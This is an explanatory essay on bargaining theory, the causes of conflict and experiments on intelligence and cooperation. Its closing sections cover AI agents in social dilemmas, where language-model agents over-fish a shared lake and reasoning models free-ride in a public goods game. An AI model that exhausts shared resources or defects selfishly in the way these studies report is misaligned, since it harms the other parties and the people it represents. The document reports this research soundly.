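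A sophisticated agent might defend itself by sometimes refusing unfair demands. Suppose two agents can share $10 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. One has bound itself to demand $6, and the other considers $5 fair. If the second agent accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the first gets slightly less than $5 on average. An agent that foresees this response does better to ask for $5.

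The defence does not prevent conflict with an agent that committed to its demand before it knew how the other side would respond. The two lose the whole $10 in about one such case in six, so the defender averages about $3.33, when giving in would have earned it $4. An agent that looks only at the consequences from that point on will therefore give in. For the defence to work, an agent has to bind itself to refuse some of the time before the other side commits.

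### The cost of waiting

Even if neither party can bind itself, the better reasoner may get the smaller share. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed why in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum. If one rejects a proposal, it makes the next one a round later, and the delay makes the sum worth less to both. After one round, the sum keeps a fraction d₁ of its value for the first party and d₂ for the second. A patient party has a d close to 1.

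Let x be the share that the first party keeps when it proposes, and y the share that the second party keeps when it proposes. The second party can always reject an offer and propose y in the next round, which is worth d₂y to it now. It accepts anything at least that good, so the first party offers exactly that much and keeps the rest, which means x = 1 − d₂y. In the same way, y = 1 − d₁x. Substituting one equation into the other gives

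$$x = \frac{1-d_2}{1-d_1 d_2}$$

If both parties have a d of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, a small advantage from going first. If the second party's d rises to 0.95, the first proposer gets 0.05/0.145, or about 34%, and the second party gets about 66%. The more patient party would have got 69% if it had proposed first, so in this example patience matters far more than going first.

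Both parties reason perfectly in this model and agree on the first offer. They differ in how much they lose by waiting, which usually depends on the circumstances of the person each agent represents. A seller whose rent is due on Friday is in a hurry, however capable her negotiating software is. A better agent might try to hide this, but Rubinstein's formula assumes that each party knows how patient the other is, and bargaining works differently when they don't.

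### Secrets that cost both sides

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that private information can prevent worthwhile trades under any rules of negotiation. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know what an object is worth to themselves, but not to the other. The two values are independent, each could lie anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap. No procedure can then guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or a party has to take part even when it expects to lose.

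Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To secure every worthwhile trade, a procedure has to give both sides a reason to be honest. One way is to charge the buyer the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's value, so that neither can get a better price by lying. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's cost is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8, and somebody else has to supply the missing 0.5. Averaged over all possible pairs, the shortfall is 1/6, which equals the entire expected surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure that meets the other conditions can work with a smaller average subsidy.

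The proof also covers haggling and bluffing. Whatever bluffs the two would use, a mediator could ask for their true values, bluff for them and reach the same result. Neither would gain by lying to the mediator, who already bluffs as well as they could. So it is enough to show that no procedure in which both answer honestly can succeed.

Without a subsidy, the best the two can do is trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 0.25. They can achieve this with a simple game in which both name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's price is higher, trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they miss a deal worth 0.2 to them together.

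The expected surplus under this rule is 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. The pair completes only 56% of the worthwhile trades, but most of those they miss would have produced small gains.

In the same game, an honest trader names its true value, while a more sophisticated, strategic trader names the price that is best for itself, given how the other trader behaves.

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
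|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Strategic | Honest | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 |
| Strategic | Strategic | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |

A strategic buyer gains at an honest seller's expense, but when both traders are strategic, each earns less than if both were honest. More intelligence would not recover this loss in group success, because both traders already reason perfectly.

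The theorem does not apply if the buyer is certain to value the object more than the seller does, because a fixed price between their ranges of possible values then secures every trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. The rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" then secures every trade that would benefit both parties. The theorem also assumes that each party's gain is the difference between the object's value and the price. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, relax this assumption and find that efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information.

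Bargaining over several things at once can also help. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties and two different assets. When the assets are worth more together than apart, an efficient procedure can exist if each party owns one, because each would pay a lot to complete the set, but not if one party owns both. The reverse holds when the assets are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. An agent that can bring more issues into a negotiation may therefore avoid some of the loss, but only under the right pattern of ownership.

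### Why rational parties fight

The parties to a war, a strike or a lawsuit have a stronger reason to settle than a buyer and seller do, because fighting uses up some of what they are fighting over. When a sale falls through, the seller still has the object. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states with rational leaders ever fail to settle. In his example, two parties can agree on how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

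An explanation of war must therefore show why the two sides didn't reach one of the better settlements, not just that each hoped to gain from fighting. Fearon accepts two main explanations: private information that the parties have reasons to misrepresent, and an inability to commit to a deal. He considers a third, that the disputed object can't be divided, logically possible but less convincing, because parties can usually add a payment or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, since drawing lots can give both parties the same odds as a war without the destruction, but only if the loser will accept the result.

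Private information can lead to war even when both parties agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose A and B are bargaining over $100, and A can make one final demand. If B refuses, they fight for the whole sum with even odds of victory. War would cost A $20. It would cost B either $10 or $40, and only B knows which. B will accept $40 or more if its cost is low, and $10 or more if its cost is high, so A can safely demand $60. But A expects $30 from war, and if it thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is high, demanding $90 is worth 0.6 × $90 + 0.4 × $30 = $66 on average. A does better to demand $90 and accept a 40% risk of war.

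B could say that it would lose little by fighting, but it would say this whether or not it was true. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, statements that require no sacrifice leave the risk of war unchanged, as long as A does not choose its demand at random. A signal has to involve some sacrifice to be believable, and a signal of that kind, such as mobilising an army, can itself make war more likely.

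Sometimes the truth would be believed but is too dangerous to tell. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more about both armies. Explaining its plan might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but would also have helped Russia defeat the plan.

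Commitment problems can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year, and A makes the demand each time. A war would cost each side $20, and the winner would take everything from then on. A has a 20% chance of winning a war this year, but both sides know that this will rise to 80% next year. B would then expect nothing from fighting, so A would demand the whole $100. B can therefore get at most this year's $100 by keeping the peace. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = $140 to B, so B attacks, and A expects only $20.

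Both would prefer a deal that gave B $150 over the two years and A $50. But A would have to leave B $50 next year, when A could simply take the money. If A's chance of winning stayed at 20%, the two would not fight and A would get $60. So A loses $40 because B expects it to grow stronger. Fearon notes that a rising state may even have reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack.

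A first-strike advantage can also make peace unstable. If whoever attacks first has a 75% chance of winning the $100, a surprise attack is worth $55 to either side after costs, and no division of the $100 can give both sides that much.

Greater intelligence would remove at least one cause of war. Two sides with the same information may disagree about who would win because the question is too complicated for them. Fearon counts this as a failure of reasoning, since perfectly rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate. He suspects such failures may explain more disagreements about who would win than secrets do. If leaders were reasoning well, an opponent's refusal to back down should sometimes persuade them that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear case in which this had happened.

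### Would highly capable AI systems avoid costly conflict?

Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni apply this way of thinking to AI in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), where AGIs are AI systems with broad, human-level or greater abilities. For such systems to end up in a costly conflict, at least one of the following must hold:

- The conflict is not costly by the systems' own standards.
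- They are capable enough to fight but not capable enough to avoid fighting.
- They could avoid it but don't have enough incentive to do so.

The case for optimism is that advanced systems may have ways to meet these conditions for peace that people lack. For example, they may be able to prove what they know. In the example with the uncertain cost of war, B would prove its cost if it were low, and A would demand $60. If B offered no proof, A could infer that B's cost was high and demand $90. B would accept either demand, so there would be no war. A buyer and seller who could prove their values would no longer face Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem either.

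Two systems might even be able to use secrets in bargaining that are dangerous to reveal to each other. They could both inspect a program, give it their military plans or reserve prices, and have it work out a settlement and then delete everything except the settlement. Japan, by contrast, could not show Russia how strong its position was without also revealing its plan.

Software may also be able to bind itself. A system that is about to grow stronger could write a limit on its future demands into its code and let its rival check it. In the two-year example, this would make A's promise of $50 believable. Systems that can read each other's code could each make their restraint conditional on the other's, as in program equilibrium. They could also bind themselves to accept the result of a lottery. A person cannot become bound in this way just by deciding to, and neither can a government whose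 successors may overrule it.

These abilities would reduce waste, but they would not make the shares equal. In the example, B still gets only $10 if its cost of war is high, and in Rubinstein's model the less patient party still gets the smaller share. An agent could have every ability needed to avoid conflict and still get a poor deal for the person it represents.

Some causes of conflict would also remain even if systems could prove things to each other. If a system wants to harm its rival as an end in itself, no settlement will give it what it wants. A system may also be clever enough to fight but have no trustworthy way to show its intentions. Sharing code proves little if the other side can't tell what the code will do or whether that code is what will run. And a party that expects to gain by striking first may attack before any inspection takes place.

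The ability to commit is also a risk, because a system that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Kokotajlo's two systems go to war because their commitments are so reliable. Better verification would help them only if they could inspect each other before they committed. If verification takes time, both may commit to incompatible demands while they wait.

Systems that can't agree on a fair division might still agree to make their conflicts less destructive, but this can backfire. Suppose two players of Chicken arrange for a crash to give them 2 each instead of 0. Holding firm now gives a player 5 if the other yields and 2 if the other doesn't, so it is always better than yielding. The safer crash has turned Chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players hold firm and get 2, although a coin toss would have given them 3 on average.

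To avoid this, the parties would have to keep bargaining as if a crash were still worth 0, and use the milder outcome only if they crashed anyway. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines how hard it is to determine whether one exists when parties can verify afterwards that commitments were kept. It gives efficient methods for some cases and proves that others are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large example quickly. More capable systems could probably find more of these improvements, but only if they looked before either side committed to a way of bargaining that ruled them out.

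## Experiments with people: intelligence in games, negotiations and teams

In theory, intelligent players can reach good or bad outcomes. To find out which they reach in practice, economists and psychologists have people play games for money or negotiate with each other, and compare the results with the participants' intelligence test scores.

Much of this research uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) compared experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their school's average score on the SAT, an American university entrance test.

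We can infer little about individual students from a school average. Suppose students cooperate 40% of the time at one school and 50% at another with a higher average score. Comparing the schools will show a link between scores and cooperation even if the strongest and weakest students within each school cooperate equally often. Students at selective schools might also be richer or know each other better. Jones's result held up under a variety of robustness checks, but a comparison between schools can't rule out every such difference.

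### Sorting players by their scores

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, avoided this problem by grouping students by their own scores on a Raven test, in which they had to pick the missing piece of a pattern. Two days later, the students with higher scores played in one session and those with lower scores in another. The experimenters didn't explain the grouping, and of about 100 students they asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that it had to do with intelligence. The experiment had 792 participants across all its versions, some of which grouped people by personality or mixed them.

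The payoffs in points were as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| Defect | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.75. When it stopped, everyone got a new partner and started again. This usually went on for 45 minutes.

Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. The higher-scoring group's cooperation rate then rose to between 80 and 90%, while the lower-scoring group's stayed at about 40%.

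The higher scorers do not seem to have had a more cooperative disposition. They were no more likely to cooperate in the first round, or to say afterwards that they had cooperated because it was right or made them feel nice. Intelligence helped them keep cooperating as the game went on. When Proto and colleagues grouped students by agreeableness instead, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, the result was almost the reverse. The more agreeable group cooperated about 10 percentage points more often at the start, but the difference was small by the end.

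Cooperation in the two groups diverged mainly because lower scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. Defecting then earns 50 points instead of 48, but if the partner retaliates, it costs 23 points in each later round of mutual defection. Proto and colleagues count it as an error because it was not the best choice under any of the strategies they found people using. They compare it to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. In one test of goal neglect, people read letters from one side of a screen and have to switch sides when a minus sign appears. Lower scorers tend to ignore the sign. In the prisoner's dilemma, each lapse invites retaliation, so a small difference in lapses can grow into a large difference in cooperation.

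If this explanation is right, intelligence should matter less in games where breaking off cooperation brings no immediate gain. In one such game, a stag hunt, two players who both hunted stag got 48 points each, and a player who switched to hare got only 25. Both groups soon learned to hunt stag and kept doing so. In another game, the players could get 48 points each, but either could take 52 and leave the other with 12. The higher-scoring group reached the compromise more often, as the explanation predicts.

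Intelligence also made less difference when future rounds were less likely. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the probability of another round was only 0.5. Mutual cooperation was still an equilibrium, since these payoffs require a probability of only 0.08, but cooperating was riskier. The table compares a player who always defects with one who plays grim trigger, cooperating until the partner defects. It shows average points per round, with later rounds weighted by their probability of taking place.

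| | Against grim trigger | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, probability 0.75 | 48 | 21.75 |
| Constant defection, probability 0.75 | 31.25 | 25 |
| Grim trigger, probability 0.5 | 48 | 18.5 |
| Constant defection, probability 0.5 | 37.5 | 25 |

When the chance of another round is 0.75, grim trigger is a better choice than always defecting if at least 16% of partners also play grim trigger. When the chance is 0.5, that share rises to 38%, so a player needs to be much more confident that strangers will cooperate.

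Proto and colleagues found that cooperation was low in both groups at 0.5, but they left out one session, which they considered anomalous, where cooperation rose. It was one of only four sessions with higher scorers, so the finding that the groups were alike is not very secure. Cooperation did not rise in the other three, so there is stronger evidence that intelligent players do not cooperate in all circumstances.

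A player's earnings depended on the group as well as on the player's own choices. Proto and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of rounds and estimated that players could expect 39.86 points a round in the higher-scoring group and 33.57 in the lower-scoring one. A player who chose the best strategy for each group would have earned 42.43 in the higher-scoring group and 36.79 in the lower-scoring one, a difference of almost 6 points a round.

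### Mixing higher and lower scorers

Sorting people by score resembles self-play in AI experiments, since everyone meets partners of similar ability. Proto and colleagues also ran sessions that mixed people of all scores, and cooperation rose among both higher and lower scorers. The higher scorers cooperated more and earned more, but the difference in earnings had narrowed by the end. *How clever people help societies work together better*, an article for general readers by Sofianos, Rustichini and Proto, describes the smarter players as teaching the others, to everyone's benefit.

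Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested this more directly with 214 people in Heidelberg. They used the same payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.75. About half the participants were split by IQ, roughly 76 to 106 in one group and 102 to 127 in the other. The rest played in mixed groups.

Mixed groups cooperated more and earned more on average than groups separated by score, but higher-scoring players initially did better apart. With their first 20 partners, players in the higher-scoring groups earned about 2.5 points more than those in mixed groups and cooperated about 10% more often. Players in the lower-scoring groups earned about 5.6 points less than those in mixed groups and cooperated about 22% less often. After that, the higher-scoring groups no longer had a significant advantage over the mixed ones, while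 the lower-scoring groups remained behind.

Whether a capability gap looks like an advantage therefore depends on the comparison. In the first study's mixed sessions, higher scorers earned more than lower scorers. In Heidelberg, however, higher scorers would have earned even more, at least early on, if all their partners had been equally able. Lower scorers gained from playing with more able people. The claim that mixing benefits everyone is true of average earnings, but not of the higher scorers.

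Higher scorers in mixed groups were also less forgiving than those who played only among themselves. If a partner defected after both had cooperated, they were less likely to cooperate in the next round. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players make mistakes carrying out their strategies, either by losing track of what the strategy requires or by choosing the wrong action. Average error rates in the data were between about 2% and 10%. A game with a continuation probability of 0.75 lasts four rounds on average, which gives two players eight chances to make a mistake. Their chance of getting through four rounds without one is 85% if each errs 2% of the time, but only 43% if each errs 10% of the time. Frequent mistakes make it less worthwhile to rely on cooperation, and in the model they lead players to choose harsher strategies, especially constant defection.

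The lower-scoring groups in Heidelberg learned to cooperate, though more slowly than the others and never completely. In the first study, cooperation in the lower-scoring groups had stayed at about 40%.

### A player's own score and the pair's average

Most of these results compare groups, but the first study also found that individual players with higher scores were less likely to defect after mutual cooperation. *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2014) compared the effect of a player's own score with that of the pair's average, using 167 players at George Mason University. Each played ten rounds with one partner. Players received $1 each if both cooperated and 25 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received $1.50 and the other player received nothing.

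In the first round, 52% of the players cooperated, and 23% still did in the last, even though they knew there would be ten rounds and backward induction therefore implied defecting from the start.

Pairs with higher average scores on a Raven test cooperated more often. Both partners cooperated in 22% of rounds overall, but the estimated rate was about 32% for pairs in which both scored one standard deviation above the mean. A player's own score, however, did not significantly predict how often that player cooperated or how much they earned.

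Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that the link between intelligence and cooperation may emerge only in pairs. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it. For an individual, a test score one standard deviation higher went with a rise in cooperation of 2.6 percentage points (95% interval about −2 to 8). For pairs, the estimate was 10 points (about 1 to 19). The intervals overlap, and the second estimate is for joint rather than individual cooperation. There was also some evidence that higher-scoring pairs earned more, with earnings 11% higher for one standard deviation in each partner's score, but this result fell just short of the usual standard of significance.

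Higher scorers were again no more likely to cooperate in the first round. But when both players had cooperated in that round, higher scorers were more likely to cooperate again in the second. This comparison includes only 51 players, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the pattern matches what Proto and colleagues found. In a stag hunt with the same players, test scores did not predict cooperation for individuals or pairs, which also fits the earlier results.

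Previous experiments had produced mixed results. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that in a game of 150 rounds, the correlation between a pair's average score and joint cooperation was only 0.1, which could easily have been chance. In another experiment, twins played 100 rounds against each other, knowing who their partner was, and the correlation was 0.31. Hirsh and Peterson found no significant relation between individuals' ability and their own cooperation in a ten-round experiment. Overall, the evidence is better for pairs and groups than for individuals.

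All of these studies measure intelligence but do not change it, so some other difference between high and low scorers could explain the results. Researchers can partly address this problem by giving people something else to remember, which leaves them less capacity for the game. Milinski and Wedekind made some players do a memory task between rounds. These players had more trouble remembering earlier moves and were less likely to use a strategy that takes account of both players' last moves. Those who used it cooperated more and earned more.

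In an experiment by Duffy and Smith, people playing a repeated game in groups of four had to remember either two or seven digits. Those with two digits cooperated somewhat more at first but moved to joint defection faster over the last five rounds. This limited evidence suggests that the mental capacity that helps people cooperate also helps them see when the end is near and defection is to their advantage.

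### Predicting what others will do

Intelligence benefits individuals more clearly in a game where players each choose a number between 0 and 100, trying to guess half of the average guess. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. If everyone guessed some higher number, each player would do better by guessing half of it.

In an experiment by Burnham and others that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe, the average guess was 34.12, so the best guess, half the average, was about 17. Players in the top 20% by IQ guessed 18 to 20 on average, while those in the bottom 30% guessed about 45. A player who reasoned to the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have been further from the right answer than the typical player in the top group. Doing well required some reasoning and a good estimate of how far the others would reason.

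Gill and Prowse studied a similar game and found that more capable players adjusted to their opponents' ability, while less capable players did not. Knowing an opponent's ability should therefore help capable players most, and it can also change how willing they are to cooperate.

### When players meet only once

Cooperation rose in the experiments with repeated games partly because defecting harmed a player's prospects in later rounds. A one-shot game has no later rounds. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* (2013) reports a laboratory experiment with the result its title describes. The proposed explanation is that human brains did not evolve for anonymous encounters between strangers who will never deal with each other again, and that more intelligent people are better at recognising that a laboratory game is such an encounter.

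Intelligent people are not always less cooperative in a single meeting, though. Burks and others had pairs of trainee truck drivers play a game in which each player started with $5. The first player could send all of it or nothing to the second, who then decided how much of their own $5 to send back. The experimenter doubled whatever either player sent, so if both sent everything, each ended up with $10.

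Trainees with higher test scores were more likely to send their money when they moved first. When they moved second, they sent back more than others did if the first player had trusted them with money, and less if not. Simple theory predicts that second movers, caring only about money, will return nothing in either case, and the higher scorers were further from this prediction. Sending money first may still have been sensible, since the first mover gained if the partner sent back more than $2.50.

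The order of moves probably matters here, because the second mover in the truck drivers' game can return a favour, while players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma can't respond to each other within a single round. But two other experiments of this kind found no significant relation between intelligence and trust, so the truck drivers' result may not apply to everyone.

### When players know each other's scores

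People in these experiments usually know nothing about their partners' ability. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of giving them some information about it. All participants took a Raven test. In half of the sessions, the screen showed each player their own score and a narrow range containing their partner's score during play. The 2021 version reports results for 430 people in three games.

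In the prisoner's dilemma, with 100 players and the same payoffs as before, players cooperated less when they could see the scores. By the tenth partner, the share who cooperated in the first round was about 15 percentage points lower than in sessions without scores. Average earnings were also lower at first, but the difference largely disappeared in the second half.

Lambrecht and colleagues attribute the drop to the higher scorer in each pair. Over the whole session, showing the scores cut that player's odds of cooperating in the first round (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting) by about 78%. They report no significant change for the lower scorer, but their estimate was a fall of about 66%, which was too imprecise to rule out no change. The lower scorers may well have become more cautious too.

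The higher scorers might have feared that a less able partner would defect, or hoped to exploit one who would cooperate anyway. The 2021 version discusses both possibilities, while the published article emphasises lack of trust. The higher scorers' first-round earnings hardly changed, while the lower scorers lost about 2 points and were more likely to cooperate with a partner who defected.

The other two games were versions of the battle of the sexes, in which two players have to settle on one of two outcomes but each prefers a different one. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. In both versions, the player who got their preferred outcome received 48 points. The other player received 25 in the first version and 12 in the second.

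When the payoffs were 48 and 25, higher scorers who could see the scores had about 32% higher odds of insisting on the outcome they preferred. The odds that the pair agreed on anything fell by 17%, and the lower scorers earned less as a result.

With payoffs of 48 and 12, the higher scorers gave way instead. Their odds of getting their preferred outcome fell by about 20%, and the lower scorers' odds rose by 37%. The pairs agreed about as often as before, but the higher scorers earned less than when nobody could see the scores. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that the visible difference in ability, together with the very unequal payoffs, gave players an obvious way to decide who should yield. People may have felt that the less able player deserved some compensation.

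The higher scorers in the last game did worse when their scores were visible, though they were no less able. Bargaining theory describes another way this can happen, in which one party gives way because it can see that the other cannot. In this game nobody was committed to anything, and knowing who had scored higher was enough to produce the effect.

### Negotiation

Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) combined the available studies in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* and found that cognitive ability was among the personal characteristics that predicted how negotiations turned out. Researchers had long believed that such characteristics had little effect. Some associations were stronger in real negotiations than in the laboratory, so laboratory studies may understate how much these characteristics matter.

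Intelligence may affect what each person gets from a negotiation, what the two get together and how satisfied they are to different degrees. Barry and Friedman (1998), in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, studied the first two separately with graduate management students. Cognitive ability made no difference when the students had to divide a fixed amount, but it was markedly related to how much they achieved together when both sides could gain.

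Suppose, for example, that an employee and a recruiter have to settle the number of vacation days and the starting date. Getting everything they want on vacation is worth 60 points to the employee and 20 to the recruiter. For the starting date, the values are reversed. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 40 points. If the employee gets the vacation and the recruiter the date, each gets 60. Many people miss this deal because they assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. To find it, they have to realize that the two sides have different priorities. Realizing this doesn't help either side win a larger share when price is the only issue.

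Other traits did matter when the amount was fixed. Barry and Friedman found that extraverted and agreeable people did worse, though less so if they had set themselves high goals. They had predicted this partly because sociable people pay more attention to the other side's first offer, which can pull the final price towards it. They also cite earlier research in which people who aimed higher got more. Someone's share of a fixed sum may therefore depend less on intelligence than on temperament and ambition, and on the patience and outside options emphasised in bargaining theory.

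Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, did not find the same benefit for joint gains. They had 130 people negotiate an employment contract in pairs and paid them partly according to the points they earned. The parties' interests were directly opposed on two of the contract's eight issues and identical on two, and the parties could gain by trading on the other four. Each person saw only their own table of points. General mental ability was unrelated to the results.

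This contradicts the earlier work less than it might seem to. Schlegel and colleagues note that the four previous studies, including Barry and Friedman's, all found a small positive relation between mental ability and joint gains. Their own study was too small to detect weak relations reliably. Intelligence probably does help a pair find a slightly better deal.

The ability to recognise emotions from faces, voices and gestures was a better predictor. People who were good at it reached deals worth more in total, and their partners earned more and found them more cooperative and likeable. A skill that improves the deal for both sides does not necessarily get the person who has it a larger share.

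### Teams

Members of a team share a goal, so what matters is how well the group does. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues say that studies of team tasks generally find that teams with a higher average IQ do better. They also point out that team members often have a reason to leave the work to others, much like a player tempted to defect.

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups a variety of tasks and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on others. The same pattern in individuals had led Spearman to propose a general factor of intelligence, so Woolley's team proposed one for groups and called it *c*. A group's *c* had a weak positive correlation with its members' average intelligence score and with their highest score. Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's feelings and if no one dominated the conversation.

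Other researchers disputed this. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran their own experiments and found that members' IQs explained most of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed existing data and questioned whether there was good evidence for a general group factor. Riedl and colleagues (2021) responded by pooling many studies and found support for the factor. They concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

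The dispute is about how much individual intelligence matters to a team, and whether group performance has a single common factor. Neither side claims that more intelligent members make a team worse. But if Woolley and Riedl are right, choosing the most intelligent people is not the best way to assemble a team, because slightly less intelligent people who work together well may outperform them.

### How far the results apply to AI systems

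Some of these findings do not depend on the players being human. If two agents retaliate against defection, a lapse by either can end their cooperation, whether it comes from a tired student or a faulty program. An agent that lapses less often should find it easier to keep cooperation going, and its earnings should depend heavily on whether its partners are equally reliable. Grouping agents by ability can also give different results from mixing them.

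Other findings may depend on motives that people share. In the ten-round game, nearly a quarter of players cooperated in the last round, when doing so could only lose them money. Players in the battle of the sexes may have given way out of a sense of fairness. People also bring to the laboratory habits they formed among neighbours and colleagues who remember how they behave, and they keep those habits even when they are anonymous. An AI system may or may not have learned similar habits from human writing, and we cannot tell which from its intelligence alone.

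The experiments also cover a narrow range of ability. The Heidelberg players had IQs between 76 and 127, and most of the other participants were students. None could plan hundreds of moves ahead or prove what a partner would do, the abilities that matter most in the theory of repeated games. Within the human range, abler groups were usually better at sustaining cooperation, but cooperation may not keep rising with ability. In a game with a known end, players who reasoned perfectly would defect from the first round, and no group of people has come close to testing this. Duffy and Smith's players defected sooner near the end when they had more mental capacity to spare, which hints that the trend could reverse.

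## AI models in social dilemmas

In the first large experiments with language models, more capable models were better at sustaining cooperation, which seemed to match the findings about people. In 2025, two studies found that models trained to reason at length cooperated much less than ordinary ones, which suggested that greater intelligence makes AI systems more selfish. Later experiments point to other explanations, such as how developers train a model and what goal researchers give it.

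### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish double by the end of the month, up to the 100-ton limit, so the five can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. Two other scenarios, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. All five agents ran on the same model, and a run lasted up to 12 months.

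Most models emptied the lake almost immediately. Groups of agents running on Llama-3-8B, a small model, never got past the first month in any scenario. Each agent took 20 tons of fish on average, a fifth of the lake, when it could have had 120 tons over the year. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%. Size alone was not enough to sustain the resource, because Llama-3-70B did no better than the 8B version.

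Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to agents being unable to work out the long-term effects of taking too much. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same made the resource last longer. Models that did better on a separate test of forming beliefs about other agents sustained the resource for longer (correlation 0.83).

Even a selfish agent has reason to leave fish in the lake if the others will too, so GovSim tests foresight at least as much as cooperative disposition. Among these early models, groups of more capable ones generally did better, but the improvement was fragile. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined a group of four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%.

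### Reasoning models in public goods games

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared four conventional models with OpenAI's early reasoning models, the o1 series and o3-mini, in a 15-round public goods game. Each group had seven agents that ran on the same model and could not communicate with each other.

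In every round, each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. When all seven agents shared one pool, an agent earned the most in a round by keeping all its tokens, as is usual in a public goods game.

Agents also chose between two institutions, each with its own pool. In one, members could spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing each other, while the other allowed neither. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Punishment created a second dilemma, because everyone benefits when somebody disciplines a free-rider, but only the punisher pays. Counting the extra 20 tokens, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

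| Model | Contributed, out of 20 | Earned per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The conventional models contributed 77% of their tokens on average and the reasoning models 48%. People who had played the original version of the game contributed 18.3 tokens, about as many as Llama-3.3-70B. In o1-mini's groups, contributions eventually collapsed to zero. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues classified the agents' explanations for their choices and found that agents appealed to the Nash equilibrium much more often in groups where cooperation collapsed than in groups where it grew.

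More reasoning did not always mean smaller contributions. Users can set o3-mini to three levels of reasoning effort, and it contributed more at the higher levels. That pattern is uncertain because the researchers could afford only one run at the high setting. They also ran o1-preview only once for the same reason.

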